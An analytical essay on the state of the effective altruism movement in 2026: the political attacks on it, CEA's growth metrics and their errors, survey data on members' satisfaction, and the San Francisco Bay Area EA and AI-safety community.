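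Critics on the left attacked the movement at the same time for almost opposite reasons. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth.

If the campaign was meant to calm fears about AI, it does not seem to have worked. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, and she writes that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began. The hacking incidents alone could explain that growth. The attacks also did not stop Anthropic from listing eight weeks after the memo appeared.

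### How CEA and its members answered

Geoffrey Miller, who describes himself as an effective altruist and a conservative, was among the first members to demand a response. He was angry that Sacks had dismissed Humans First, an AI safety group Miller belongs to, as a campaign by effective altruists to turn the right against the AI industry. In *AI Czar attacks EA. (Again.)*, he called the episode the most serious public relations crisis in the movement's history, worse than FTX, and asked whether its leading organisations were "asleep at the wheel".

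Other members doubted that the attacks were so serious. One found that Wikipedia's article on effective altruism was getting fewer visits than during OpenAI's board dispute, and far fewer than after FTX. Miller replied that people who repeat an insult on X don't look it up on Wikipedia first, which is a fair objection to using page views to measure hostility. The attacks also differed in kind from the FTX scandal, which exposed a real crime by a prominent member. Trump's allies mostly denounced beliefs that effective altruists had published themselves.

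CEA's media manager told Miller that its communications staff were taking the matter seriously, and invited him to email for details. By November its chief executive, Zachary Robinson, was responding publicly. In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report, he said that EA's ideas were "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them and that the community could explain itself better. He saw the scrutiny as an opportunity because people were curious, and said it would be false to equate EA with AI safety. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it good that the movement had no leader or spokesperson, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA press kit* lists spokespeople for journalists, including Robinson, but they can speak only for CEA.

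One person who replied to Miller thought CEA was spending too little on marketing and communications. From public figures, he estimated that it spent $0.8–0.9 million on them in 2025, about 4% of its total spending. He suggested raising this to 10% or even 15%, or $2–3 million, which is what 80,000 Hours has spent on marketing each year since 2022. He had heard that CEA struggled to find people who were good at communications and also fully understood EA, and he wondered whether the second requirement was too strict. Miller agreed, and wanted CEA to have at least a couple of people who had done publicity for other kinds of organisations.

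Others preferred to ignore the attack, arguing that a reply would make it look more serious than it was and that doing good would repair the movement's reputation in time. One member created a "Declaration of Effective Americanism", which Miller signed, saying that Americanism was, or should be, in line with EA.

Peter Singer responded in October with *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), arguing that the Pentagon's slogan revealed more about the people who wrote it than about effective altruism. He pointed out that donors using evaluators such as GiveWell had directed $1.4 billion to charities expected to save more than 340,000 lives. That is about $4,100 per life, which fits GiveWell's estimates for its top charities. He also said that most people who know the movement's tenets support it. This is only slightly reassuring, because people who have learned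 about effective altruism were probably more sympathetic to begin with, and the campaign was aimed at people who had never heard of it.

Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, defended the movement by listing work missing from the headlines, such as removing lead from paint and funding the final trial of a malaria vaccine. She thought a loud minority had come to represent everyone because so many members kept quiet.

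### Did the movement provoke the attack?

Some critics think effective altruists brought this on themselves by seeking influence. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he issued a warning that more than a hundred million people read within a day. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had feared AI long before he joined a lab and had timed his exit with support from a network skilled at handling the media.

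Goertzel concedes that Coxon's fears seem heartfelt, and Coxon's warning cost him money because he left two months before his shares vested. But Coxon already believed that AI could kill everyone, so his warning reveals less about what he saw inside the company than a former sceptic's would. Olvera also gives the critics some support. After many conversations, she suspects that more of the people who predict near-certain doom believe in a smaller risk and exaggerate their confidence to make others act.

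Members argued mainly about whether conservatives had good reason to dislike them. A Canadian member told Miller that MAGA was a natural enemy, because effective altruists want to widen people's concern to foreigners and animals and MAGA wants to narrow it to "real Americans". Miller called this "outrageously partisan" and a good example of how EA had alienated conservatives. Another member said that people can oppose a sharp rise in immigration without despising immigrants. Some seemed to welcome the attack, hoping it would attract young people on the left. Miller thought this would turn the movement into another left-wing cause after 15 years of trying to stay non-partisan.

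The Pentagon posted its slogan within days of a call to slow AI development, a policy that people connected with EA had spent years and a lot of money making respectable. Neither a clash of values nor a history of rudeness to conservatives explains the timing, since effective altruists were buying bed nets for foreigners and campaigning for hen welfare throughout Trump's first term without the Pentagon posting slogans about it. In this sense, their influence did provoke the attack. But people who try to change the law should expect opponents, and provoking them is not by itself a mistake.

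Influence doesn't explain why Trump's allies targeted effective altruism and Anthropic. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had all called for a slowdown, and none of them is known as an effective altruist. Trump's allies instead chose a movement whose surveyed members are about 70% left-leaning, some of whom worry about the welfare of shrimp, and a company with which the administration was already quarrelling. Abortion and veganism have no bearing on AI policy, so the adviser probably mentioned them because they would put off conservatives. "Effective altruism" was a convenient label for opponents who already had a reason to attack. Keeping quieter would probably not have spared the movement, since Anthropic gained little from trying to distance itself.

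### Do members owe it to the movement to use its name?

In October 2025, a year before the campaign, Will MacAskill urged members to stop hiding. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (MacAskill, 2025), he argued that after FTX the community had adopted a "PR mentality", in which people asked what was good for EA's brand before asking what was true. He thought this had failed even as PR, because it made online discussion duller and left many people believing that EA was finished. He also argued that putting appearances first leads people to hold wrong beliefs and work on the wrong problems. Since EA would be controversial whatever its members did, he thought they might as well be honest.

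He wanted experienced members to write on the Forum, attend conferences and mention EA when they appeared on podcasts, and he said they should feel a bit of "civic duty" about it. He did not ask them to follow a party line. He thought that speaking about EA on two podcasts a year instead of none would make a large difference.

The argument for a duty to keep using the name is that each person who drops it damages the reputation of those who keep it. Suppose that 100 well-known people hold EA ideas and one of them is a fraudster. If all 100 use the name, 1% of the group the public sees are fraudsters. If 90 of the honest ones start calling themselves "adjacent", the share rises to 10%, though nobody's conduct has changed. Each of the 90 made a sensible career decision, but together they worsened the reputation of the nine honest people who remain. Members also argue that people who took funding,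 staff or training from the community should say so, because donors will not keep paying for benefits that nobody acknowledges.

Some members reply that the community has to earn this loyalty first. An early comment under MacAskill's post called the movement "broken", perhaps beyond repair. The commenter wanted a broader movement that put less emphasis on intellect and more on organising, and in which people could see who was in charge and how the community held wrongdoers to account. They were spending more and more of their time helping an ethical humanist society instead. In *jws s shortform* on the Forum, jws praised a member's appeal to own one's EA affiliation, especially its distinction between affiliation and identity, but admitted that they identified with EA less than they had in years.

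This reply shows a weakness in the word "civic". Citizens owe duties to a state partly because they can vote out its government, and effective altruists have no vote on who runs CEA or how Coefficient Giving spends its money. Hoeijmakers welcomes the absence of a leader, but it also leaves unhappy members with nobody to remove. The political campaign has also made the duty riskier. MacAskill thought that more controversy would do little harm, but he wrote before the Pentagon had a slogan against EA, and a member hoping to work for the American government now has much more to lose from appearing on a podcast.

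These objections still leave people with a narrower duty to describe their ties to EA accurately when asked directly, whatever they think of the community, because the person asking deserves a true answer. Using the name unprompted is a favour to other members, and the people who gained most from the movement have the most reason to do it. By that standard, Daniela Amodei should have given Wired a fuller answer in 2025, while the newcomer who vowed at their first meetup never to use the label owes the movement very little.

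## How strong the community is

Participation in the effective altruism community grew by 20–25% in 2025 after two years of decline, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism. The Centre counts what people do rather than how many call themselves effective altruists, a number that would be a poor measure because many active members avoid the name. In surveys, most members say they are fairly satisfied and expect to stay, but the longest-standing members are the least satisfied, and people who have left rarely answer.

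### How CEA counts people

CEA's engagement funnel has six tiers, and its staff measured four of them in 2025. They assign each person to a tier based on what that person did during the calendar year.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) counts someone as "exploring" EA if they read at least three pages of effectivealtruism.org, click a link in the newsletter, log in to the EA Forum or go to an introductory event. Someone is "actively involved" if they attend an EAGx conference, finish an online course, or read 20 Forum posts and write at least one post or comment. People who go to EA Global are counted as "committing to impact", because the conference's admissions staff look for roughly the people that tier describes. For the highest tier it measures, high-impact jobs, CEA's staff search public LinkedIn data and count only people who took part in a CEA programme in the previous three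 calendar years.

| Tier | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring EA | 47,000 | 58,000 | 23% |
| Actively involved | 8,000 | 10,000 | 25% |
| Committing to impact | 3,900 | 4,900 | 26% |
| In high-impact jobs | 2,250 | 2,700 | 20% |

CEA reports 25% for each of the first three tiers, which is consistent with these rounded counts. Its target had been 7.5–10%.

Each tier includes everyone in the tiers above it, so the 58,000 explorers include the 10,000 people who were actively involved. About 48,000 people explored EA in 2025 without becoming actively involved, up from 39,000 in 2024. This increase accounts for 9,000 of the 11,000 people added.

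The count starts again every January, so someone who attended EA Global in 2024 but only clicked a newsletter link in 2025 would drop from the third tier to the first. Angelina Li, who wrote CEA's report on its growth, prefers yearly activity to running totals because many newsletter subscribers never open an email. The newsletter had almost 64,000 subscribers in early 2026, but fewer than a quarter of that number clicked a link in it during 2025.

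Yearly activity is the better measure of current interest, but CEA publishes only the totals, which don't show how many people left. The committing tier could have grown from 3,900 people in 2024 to 4,900 by losing 10% of its members and adding 1,390 others, or by losing 30% and adding 2,170.

### Where the growth came from

Most of the growth in the exploring tier may have come from the website. The number of people who viewed three or more pages rose by 9,208, to 40,208, equal to 84% of the tier's total increase. The true share is probably lower, because some visitors also subscribed to the newsletter or went to an event. CEA doesn't collect visitors' names, so its staff have to guess how many visitors they have already counted elsewhere.

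Some of the extra visitors may not have been new to the movement either. Sarah Cheng (2026), who ran CEA's online team until she left for 80,000 Hours, wrote that her team had moved the EA Opportunities Board to effectivealtruism.org. The board lists openings for people who want to do good, and is regularly the most viewed page on the site. People who had used it at its old address would have raised the website's figures by following it to the new one.

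EA Global attendance is a stronger sign of interest because people have to apply and travel. It rose 28%, from 2,294 in 2024 to 2,943 in 2025. CEA's staff say they didn't lower the bar for admission, and they credit much of the rise to moving the East Coast conference to New York and sending more emails. The rise shows that the 2024 conferences hadn't reached everyone willing to attend, but not that the number of willing people had grown.

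EA Global attendees and the most engaged members of supported groups make up at most about 3,300 of the 4,900 people in the committing tier. The remaining 1,600 or more probably qualified through their jobs, since CEA generally counts people in the higher tiers in the lower ones too.

The jobs figure is the closest of these measures to what the movement is for, but it has problems too. CEA's staff estimated the full year's growth from the months up to November, because a fault at a data supplier stopped them from collecting the figure after that. About 30% of the increase came from professionals who already had high-impact jobs and took part in a CEA programme for the first time. CEA does not claim to have caused the other job changes. Its staff also think this tier grew by about 20% in 2024, when participation in most of their programmes was falling. If so, the number of jobs depends at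 least partly on things other than the community's health, such as how much money employers have for hiring.

Alongside its counts, CEA printed growth rates for individual programmes, and several of them are wrong.

| Programme | 2024 | 2025 | CEA's figure | Correct figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGx and similar conferences | 2,866 | 3,238 | 20% | 13% |
| Introductory course graduates, pilot universities | 113 | 235 | 209% | 108% |
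| Highly engaged members, pilot universities | 36 | 84 | 233% | 133% |
| Highly engaged members, other supported groups | about 200 | about 275 | 135% | 38% |

The last three rows seem to give the 2025 count as a percentage of the 2024 count, instead of the percentage increase. The reason for the EAGx error isn't clear. These errors don't affect the tier totals, which are based on counts of people. But the university programmes' growth looks much less dramatic in absolute numbers, since a 133% rise means 48 more students.

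CEA's spending rose by only 0.4% on a like-for-like basis, so most of the growth did not come from a larger budget. The actively involved and committing tiers both grew by about 25%, while costs fell by 7% for the actively involved tier and rose by 3% for the committing tier. The cost per person therefore fell by roughly a quarter in the actively involved tier and a sixth in the committing tier. Costs for the exploring tier rose by 24%, about as fast as the number of people in it. Including marketing and communications, they rose by 59%, which would make each explorer about 27% more expensive. CEA's staff reply that much of this marketing was meant to improve EA's reputation rather than to attract people.

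They also left out the grants that pay organisers of city and national groups. Their data on these grants were poor, and they had not tried to expand the programme. They guessed that including the grants would have brought the growth rates "somewhat down".

CEA is not a neutral judge of the result, because it measures its own programmes to reassure people about the whole movement. Robinson and his chief of staff (2026) wrote that growth would be among the clearest signals that EA is "worth listening to". They recalled a journalist who had wanted to write that EA wasn't dead but lacked the data, and added, "now we have receipts". Still, CEA's staff published enough of their method for outsiders to find the mistakes, and they acknowledge that their model, which tracks contact with CEA, "will miss a lot".

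Their report also has evidence of deeper commitment. At EA Global and EAGx events in 2025, 151 people took the 10% Pledge and 205 took a trial pledge. Giving What We Can counts a trial pledge as a tenth of a full one, so the total was equivalent to 171.5 full pledges, up from 97.7 in 2024. Taking a pledge shows much more commitment than reading three web pages, and this total grew three times as fast as the tiers did.

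### Has the community recovered from 2022?

A year of 25% growth means less if the community had shrunk a lot beforehand. For this reason, Vasco Grilo, a regular Forum contributor, asked CEA to publish the size of each tier over a longer period. CEA describes the declines of 2023 and 2024 as moderate but hasn't published comparable totals for those years.

Applications to EA Global, the community's main conference, fell 42% in two years, from 5,988 in 2022 to 4,036 in 2023 and 3,460 in 2024. Its staff approved 76% of applications in 2022 and 84% in 2024, partly because they had begun to require less knowledge of EA from people with a lot of work experience. At these rates, the number of approved applications fell 36%, from about 4,550 to about 2,920.

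If attendance fell by the same proportion and then rose by 28% in 2025, it was still about 18% below its 2022 level. This estimate is rough, because some successful applicants don't attend and others go to more than one conference. The 2025 London conference drew a record 1,596 people, compared with 1,300–1,500 at each EA Global event in 2022, but total attendance could still have been lower than in 2022.

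The year 2022 may be an unfair standard, since FTX was funding a boom that nobody could have sustained. But the comparison shows that most of EA Global's growth in 2025 could have been recovery.

### The Forum

Use of the EA Forum barely changed in 2025, despite the growth elsewhere. The number of people who logged in rose 1%, from 11,318 in 2024 to 11,419, while the number who read at least 20 posts and wrote something fell from 1,809 to 1,798. For people with no local group, the Forum can be most of their contact with the community. In the 2022 EA Survey, 36% of highly engaged respondents said the online community had been important in getting them involved.

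Monthly users of the EA Forum peaked at 5,509 in November 2022, when FTX collapsed and people came to read about the scandal, and fell 35% to 3,561 two years later. Conference applications fell by a similar amount, which suggests that enthusiasm was falling across the community and not just on the Forum. But the scandal makes November 2022 a misleading point of comparison. In *What are we doing about the EA Forum?*, Cheng (2025) noted that usage in 2024 was still higher than in early 2022, before the crisis. She later wrote that "drama" attracts more engagement than anything else and produces the worst discussions, so a scandal can raise user numbers without making the community stronger.

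Usage of the EA Forum stopped falling around the end of 2024, even though CEA was cutting the Forum's staff. The team shrank from 3.5 full-time equivalents in January 2025 to 2.5 in June, when Cheng (2025), in *EA Forum update (June 2025)*, put its cost at about $600,000 a year. She later reported that the team had gone from about five to two over the whole period of cuts, and then to a little over 1.5 in 2026.

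Grilo used these figures to question whether the Forum was worth its cost. Its users spent about 240 hours a day on it, so each hour cost CEA about $6. He doubted that users would pay that much, and concluded that CEA should spend less on the Forum. Will Aldred objected that the right measure was how much good the Forum helps people do. He guessed that his work over four years had been worth at least $1 million to the world and that the Forum had contributed a fifth of that, or $200,000. He had spent roughly 500 hours reading it, so he put the benefit at about $400 an hour.

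Aldred is right about what CEA should measure, but his result depends almost entirely on two guesses about himself. The staff cuts are better evidence about the cost. Usage held steady with less than half the staff, so the staff who were cut cannot have been adding much to usage, at least in the short run. Cheng had been surprised by how little her team's technical work affected engagement, even when the changes had seemed certain to help.

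She was more worried about quality. She warned in June 2025 that cutting staff risked losing most of the Forum's value, and by 2026 she no longer trusted the community to correct itself without more active moderation. She thought growth was the wrong goal for the Forum and wrote that she would prefer a smaller, healthier one.

Readers disagreed about whether the site's tone was a problem. One called titotal said the site was "just not a lot of fun", with a tone like an academic paper's and little tolerance for jokes or bad grammar. Joanna Michalska also found it intimidating, but wanted it to stay that way. She had watched several online groups become more casual, attract more users and lose the people who had made them worth joining. If she is right, keeping a forum where people write seriously could mean accepting a flat number of users.

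### What members say about the community

The main source on what participants think of the community, which CEA's counts don't measure, is the EA Survey. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works closely with the movement, runs the survey. In 2024 it had 2,078 respondents, all of whom chose to take part. Nobody has a list of everyone in the community, so the researchers can't draw a random sample, and they suspect that less engaged people are less likely to answer.

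Respondents rate their satisfaction with the community from 1 to 10.

| Survey | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 7.26 |
| 2022, all respondents | 7.16 |
| 2022, after FTX collapsed | 6.95 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 6.77 |
| 2024 | 7.11 |

The average fell by only 0.15 points between 2020 and 2024, which could be chance. But the 2022 average of 7.16 combines responses from before and after the FTX collapse. Sleegers and Moss reported in *EA Survey 2022* that people who answered after the collapse gave an average of 6.95, so the earlier respondents must have averaged more than 7.16.

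The winter 2023–24 score comes from a smaller survey of 398 people, whom Rethink Priorities recruited differently. It emailed earlier respondents who had agreed to be contacted again and announced the survey on the Forum, in a post that also advertised a survey about harassment. Respondents recruited by email were more satisfied than the others. With a sample this small, chance could move the average by about 0.17 points in either direction, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 6.77 and 7.11.

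Part of the gap probably reflects a real fall in satisfaction. Among people the researchers could identify in both surveys, satisfaction had fallen by about 0.4 points since the weeks after the FTX collapse, though the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 0.9. Over the previous year, 39% of the winter respondents had become less engaged and 29% more engaged. About 31% still promoted EA projects but had stopped referring to "EA", and 6% had permanently stopped promoting EA. Most kinds of withdrawal were common only among people who rated their satisfaction below the midpoint of the scale.

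One reader thought the true mood was worse than the satisfaction score suggested. The reader expected more people to give the lowest ratings as satisfaction fell, but almost nobody gave a 1, so the reader concluded that the unhappiest people were missing from the sample. The same reader wanted a new study of the community's growth. Rethink Priorities' staff agreed that this should be a priority but said they had been unable to find a funder. As a result, the most detailed figures on the movement's size come from CEA, which is trying to make it grow.

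The number of survey respondents might be a sign of the community's size. In 2020, 1,621 people answered the question about gender. That number doubled to 3,245 in 2022, then fell by 41% to 1,916 in 2024. Conference applications rose and fell in a similar way, but the number of respondents also depends on how widely people advertise the survey and how long it takes to complete.

### Newcomers and long-standing members

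Satisfaction varies most with when people joined. In 2024, respondents who had become involved before 2010 averaged 6.25, and those who joined in 2024 averaged 7.55. This 1.3-point gap is almost nine times the change in the overall average since 2020.

Long-standing members were already less satisfied before FTX collapsed, so the collapse can't fully explain their lower satisfaction. Members may grow disappointed over time, or the first people to join may always have been harder to please. Only a study that follows the same people for years could distinguish these explanations. Unhappy veterans leaving can't explain the pattern, because that would raise the average among those who remain. If many have left, the early joiners as a whole are probably less happy than 6.25 suggests.

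Recruitment can hide this kind of disappointment. Suppose half of the respondents are veterans with an average satisfaction of 6.8 and half are newcomers with an average of 7.5, which gives an overall average of 7.15. If the veterans' average falls to 6.5 while newcomers, still averaging 7.5, grow to two-thirds of the sample, the overall average rises to 7.17. A community that grows as fast as CEA wants could look content in every survey while its experienced members became steadily less satisfied.

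Newcomers have only partly replaced the community's older members. The survey's average respondent was 27.4 in 2014 and 32.4 in 2024. The average age would have risen by ten years if nobody had joined or left, and hardly at all if new students had steadily replaced older members. Fewer respondents are now students, and more are employed. The share whose main career strategy is earning to give rose from 10% in 2022 to 15% in 2024, after years in which career advisers had steered people towards other work.

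In 2024, 86% of respondents thought it likely that they would still be involved in three years, 9% put the odds at about even and 5% thought it unlikely. The figures for 2022 were almost identical. Long-standing members were less satisfied than newcomers but about as likely to expect to stay, which is the best evidence against the idea that they are withdrawing.

But people's expectations about themselves are a weak guide to what they will do, and the survey's records cannot confirm them. Researchers tried to trace roughly 3,200 people from the 2022 survey, and about 77% of them did not reappear in 2024. Many are probably still involved but skipped a long questionnaire or used a different email address. Some must have left, but the data don't show how many.

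Being more involved seems to bring larger benefits and larger costs. In 2024, highly engaged respondents were more satisfied with the community than others (7.33 versus 6.83) and more often said their involvement had improved their mental health (40% versus 33%). They were also twice as likely to say it had harmed their mental health (18% versus 9%). Men were 0.37 points more satisfied than everyone else and made up 69% of respondents, so the overall average mostly reflects their experience.

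The latest public satisfaction scores date from before the Trump administration's campaign, the dispute over Caroline Ellison and Anthropic's listing, any of which could have united members or driven some away. CEA's *Take the 2025 EA Forum user survey* (2025) invited Forum users to respond until August 2025, and Rethink Wellbeing, which runs mental health programmes for members, has surveyed the community to plan its work for 2026. Neither organisation appears to have published its results.

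Finding out who has left would not be expensive, because about nine in ten respondents to the 2022 survey logged in or gave an email address. The survey's organisers could send one question to those who agreed to further contact but have not reappeared, asking whether they still take part. The answers would be a better measure of the community's strength than another year of website visits.

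## The San Francisco Bay Area: more influence, weaker local groups

Anthropic and OpenAI are based in San Francisco, and many of the nonprofits that study the dangers of AI have offices across the bay in Berkeley. If money and jobs from AI companies are changing effective altruism, the change should be easiest to see there. Effective altruists in the Bay Area live among people with growing wealth and power, but their local groups haven't simply declined. Few effective altruists in the area belonged to a local group even in 2024, and the main group in San Francisco nearly closed in early 2026 but then recovered.

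### How many effective altruists live there

The 2024 EA Survey had more respondents from London than from the Bay Area. The headcounts below are the published percentages multiplied by all 2,078 respondents, so they are slightly too high if some people skipped the location question.

| Place | Share of respondents | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| London | 6.7% | 139 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 5.7% | 118 |
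| Washington, DC | 3.8% | 79 |
| New York | 3.3% | 69 |

Four-fifths of respondents lived somewhere else. Relative to population, London and the Bay Area were about level, with roughly 15 respondents per million residents.

The Bay Area's share was lower than in the survey's early years, while Washington's had mostly been rising. Rethink Priorities warned against reading such changes as growth or decline, because a city's result depends partly on how hard local organisers push people to respond. The Bay Area and London differed by only about 21 respondents, and one organiser with a good mailing list could have recruited that many.

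Few of the Bay Area's survey respondents belonged to a local group, and Rethink Priorities singled out the area as a large hub with especially low membership. Across the United States, only 21.9% of respondents were members, compared with 40–80% in many smaller countries. The Bay Area's low membership may reflect the age of its community more than weakness. Long-standing members often stay involved through their jobs and friends after they stop going to meetings. In a city with a new community, the group may be the only way to take part, and its organiser may have asked everyone to fill in the survey.

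The survey is a poor guide to the size of the Bay Area community. The organisers of an August 2026 conference planned for around 500 people from the region, according to *EAGxBerkeley 2026*. This is four times the survey's headcount, although it was a target and not a count of attendees. The survey also predates Anthropic's listing by about two years, and it predates the opening of the building where much of San Francisco's EA community now meets.

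### The group that nearly closed

In January 2026 the lead organiser of Effective Altruism San Francisco (EA SF) announced that they would leave within a few months to work on policy in Washington. They expected the group to go dormant unless someone replaced them. The simplest version of the job, inviting people to a monthly takeaway lunch in a rooftop park, would take about an hour a week, while a fuller version with an event every weekend would take five or six hours.

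The organiser gave several reasons why the work was harder in San Francisco than elsewhere. EA events competed with robot boxing matches, rationalist meetups and dinners in shared houses, and many potential attendees already had enough friends in the movement. Talks on AI safety, animal welfare and global health each drew a largely separate crowd, so the group had few regulars. The organiser also thought the community's attention had moved away from EA as a whole and towards AI safety alone.

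Only the last of these reasons suggests that interest in EA itself is fading. People who skip an EA lunch because they are having dinner with four other effective altruists are still part of the community. But anyone can turn up to a public lunch, while a newcomer who doesn't know the host can't join a private dinner. A community that meets mainly through friendships can therefore be active but almost closed to newcomers.

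The organiser thought the group was worth saving partly because many Anthropic employees and a few from OpenAI had attended its meetings. These employees could donate their new wealth or move into safety work at their companies. The group could also discuss subjects such as the welfare of AI systems, which AI safety groups tend to avoid because they want to look respectable.

Jen Ba, an AI safety career coach, took over. Effective Altruism SF (2026) sent newsletters in April, May and June, and the April issue already looked back on recent events. Other groups' events filled much of the calendar. Effective Altruism SF's *Welcome to May* (2026) listed the group's own upcoming discussion evening, a coworking day and book launch run by a local venue, and six "adjacent" entries, including a talk on AI safety funding, a film night and an animal rights day.

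Public guest lists give a rough idea of demand. The events site Luma listed about 50 sign-ups for the discussion evening on what a better future with AI might look like. The calendar of Mox, a coworking space, listed about 60 for an introduction to effective altruism held there. Signing up is free and some people never arrive, so attendance was probably lower.

Ba's largest project was about AI safety. In July she organised a hackathon that drew about 65 people and 34 projects. Six days later she held a career fair, where 16 organisations had stalls. In Ba (2026), *AI Safety Career Fair & Builders Summit SF*, she guessed that around 40% of those at the fair came from outside the movement's usual circles, including people who worked in cybersecurity. She wanted to reach such people because she had concluded that a 30-person EA event for newcomers achieved little beyond introductions, and that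 it made little sense to send people who cared about AI safety to an EA conference if they didn't share EA's wider outlook.

Of the people who answered her feedback form, 72% said the fair had helped their plans in AI safety, and 16% were now pursuing something they had not considered before. The organisations were less enthusiastic, rating it 3.74 out of 5 on average. Ba had set up a way for them to interview promising people after the fair, but none used it. One person complained that there were "not enough roles for the number of people in the room". The fair clearly introduced people to employers, but these results don't show that it got anyone a job.

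The group recovered but remained fragile. Ba fell ill the day before the hackathon and would have had to postpone it if a volunteer had not stepped in. EA SF had no funding of its own, because the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for community projects, had frozen its grants and other grants were late. Manifund was paying for Ba's time until around the end of September. Many of the wealthiest people ever to take an interest in effective altruism worked in the same city but could not yet sell most of their shares.

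### Mox, Berkeley and private circles

Much of San Francisco's EA life now happens at Mox, which Austin Chen of Manifund founded in February 2025. Its organisers drew inspiration from three shared spaces in Berkeley (Constellation, Lighthaven and FAR Labs), according to *Fundraising for Mox*. Six weeks after opening, Mox had two floors and just over 40 members. A year later it had four floors, 183 active members and 15 private offices, and had hosted 377 events, according to Mox's *An incubator & community space in SF*. On a typical day, 50 to 80 people worked there.

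Staff who were asking for donations kept these counts, but they are the best available measure of the local scene, and they show quick growth. The EA group is a small part of that scene. EA SF met at Mox every two weeks, which would make about 26 events a year, or 7% of the total. Other events there included a 350-person conference on AI and animal welfare, a 300-person hackathon, and a question-and-answer session with Scott Wiener, a state senator who wrote one of California's AI safety laws.

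Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, many of whom belong to the rationalist community around LessWrong, also meet there every month. One gathering, *San Francisco ACX Meetups Everywhere Spring 2026*, offered short talks and welcomed children. Some regulars feel the wider scene has become less casual. Smitty, a writer who had started going to AI safety meetups less often, complained that they had become bigger, fancier, "more pretentious" and more expensive.

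Mox pays for most of this by renting out space. Its staff expected to take in $1.4 million in 2026, 70% of it from memberships and offices, and to spend $1.5 million. They also expected costs to settle at about $150,000 a month, which over the whole year would have meant a shortfall of $400,000, close to the $450,000 they were trying to raise. Chen wrote that his team spent a lot of time "chasing random opportunities to pay our bills", such as leasing offices to technology start-ups. Renting to local businesses therefore helped support the EA community but also took staff time away from it.

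Joel Becker, who works at METR, called Mox "the only game in town" for AI safety in San Francisco. He called this a sad state of affairs and wanted Constellation to move to the city from Berkeley. Becker disclosed that he lives with Chen, but he had little reason to invent the weakness he described, and Chen agreed with him. Chen didn't expect Constellation to move soon, if ever.

Chen had hoped that lab employees would use Mox in the evenings and at weekends. In notes on what to do in 2026, staff at Mox admitted that they were "not doing a great job of it", and that the building was in a run-down area too far to walk to from many labs. METR was considering offices close to the big labs instead. The same notes proposed bringing lab employees and safety researchers together at social events, and also building an independent counterweight to the labs, perhaps by organising protests. One building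 can do both, but lab employees may hesitate to socialise where people are planning protests against their employers.

Mox, Manifund and EA SF depend heavily on Chen, who founded Mox and runs Manifund, which paid EA SF's organiser. In September, CEA stopped giving Manifund a platform at its events over the hiring of Caroline Ellison. The sanction fell on one of the main supporters of the city's EA group. It didn't cover Mox or EA SF, but a loss of donors at Manifund could affect both.

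Chen wrote that AI safety could feel like a "cutthroat tournament" in which people compete for grants, jobs, fellowships and even rooms in shared houses. This fits what the EA SF organiser said about dinners and friend groups, and together the two accounts suggest that many important contacts happen by invitation. Neither writer counted anything, and nobody knows how many people these private networks leave out.

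CEA also held EA Global at a hotel in central San Francisco from 13 to 15 February 2026, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Global*. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for it. No attendance figure appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the event grew. CEA's events staff described the 2025 New York conference as their largest in the United States for years, so the biggest American conference was no longer in the Bay Area.

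### The pull on people elsewhere

People in these communities have long felt pressure to move to the Bay Area. In 2018 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described efforts to recruit rationalists to Berkeley as "very aggressive". *Changes in Community Dynamics*, written a few years later, argued that effective altruism had become the stronger force, drawing people from all over the world. It warned that organisers might leave local groups for Bay Area jobs faster than the groups could replace them, and that the supply of new people could collapse if too many groups lost their organisers at once. CEA even advertised its grants for organisers as good preparation for other jobs.

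A reader in Philadelphia once felt a duty to stay there, so that people outside the Bay Area could still find ambitious effective altruists nearby. The reader had begun to doubt that staying did much good after too many meetups with people who thought trying to solve problems was pointless. But a friend who had lived in the Bay Area warned that many projects there were "kinda dumb".

The collapse has not happened so far, and CEA's programmes grew worldwide in 2025, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building Sustainable Momentum*. People also leave the Bay Area, and San Francisco nearly lost its EA group when the organiser moved to Washington.

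In the 2024 survey, 12.4% of respondents living in the United States came from another country, compared with 34.1% in Britain. That is about 89 people in the whole United States and 96 in Britain, so the United States was not the only country that attracted many people from abroad. These figures leave out Americans who moved to California from other states. They also predate the surge in Anthropic's value, which may have made the Bay Area more attractive.

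By 2026 the appeals to move had become direct, and Abraham Rowe complained of hearing them daily. Chen offered prizes for essays on why San Francisco's AI safety scene was "so weak" and how to improve it. One winner, Itsi Weinstock, told animal advocates, "You need to move to San Francisco." He argued that people there will decide how AI treats animals, and that advocates should be nearby when they do. He had dreaded leaving Australia himself, and admitted he had no particular job to offer anyone. Another winner, Chris, thought it was worth spreading ideas about AI safety in the city even among people who would never work on it, because local attitudes would influence how the labs build AI.

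Chen agreed with both in *Twelve essays we liked on EA funding, SF fieldbuilding, and decision-relevant forecasting*, calling San Francisco "orders of magnitude more important than other cities". He runs a venue there, and Weinstock was helping him with projects for animals, so both had reasons to want more people to come. They gave no example of a newcomer who had changed a lab's decision. Holden Karnofsky influenced Anthropic's safety policy through his professional work, a much stronger connection than living a few streets away. Mox's staff had found it hard to attract lab employees even from that distance.

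### Lab employees' political donations

Political donations are easier to measure, because American law requires campaigns and committees to disclose them. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding Leading the Future, a network of political committees that opposes strict regulation of AI. In 2026 seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a committee formed partly to counter that network, according to Fearn (2026), in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*.

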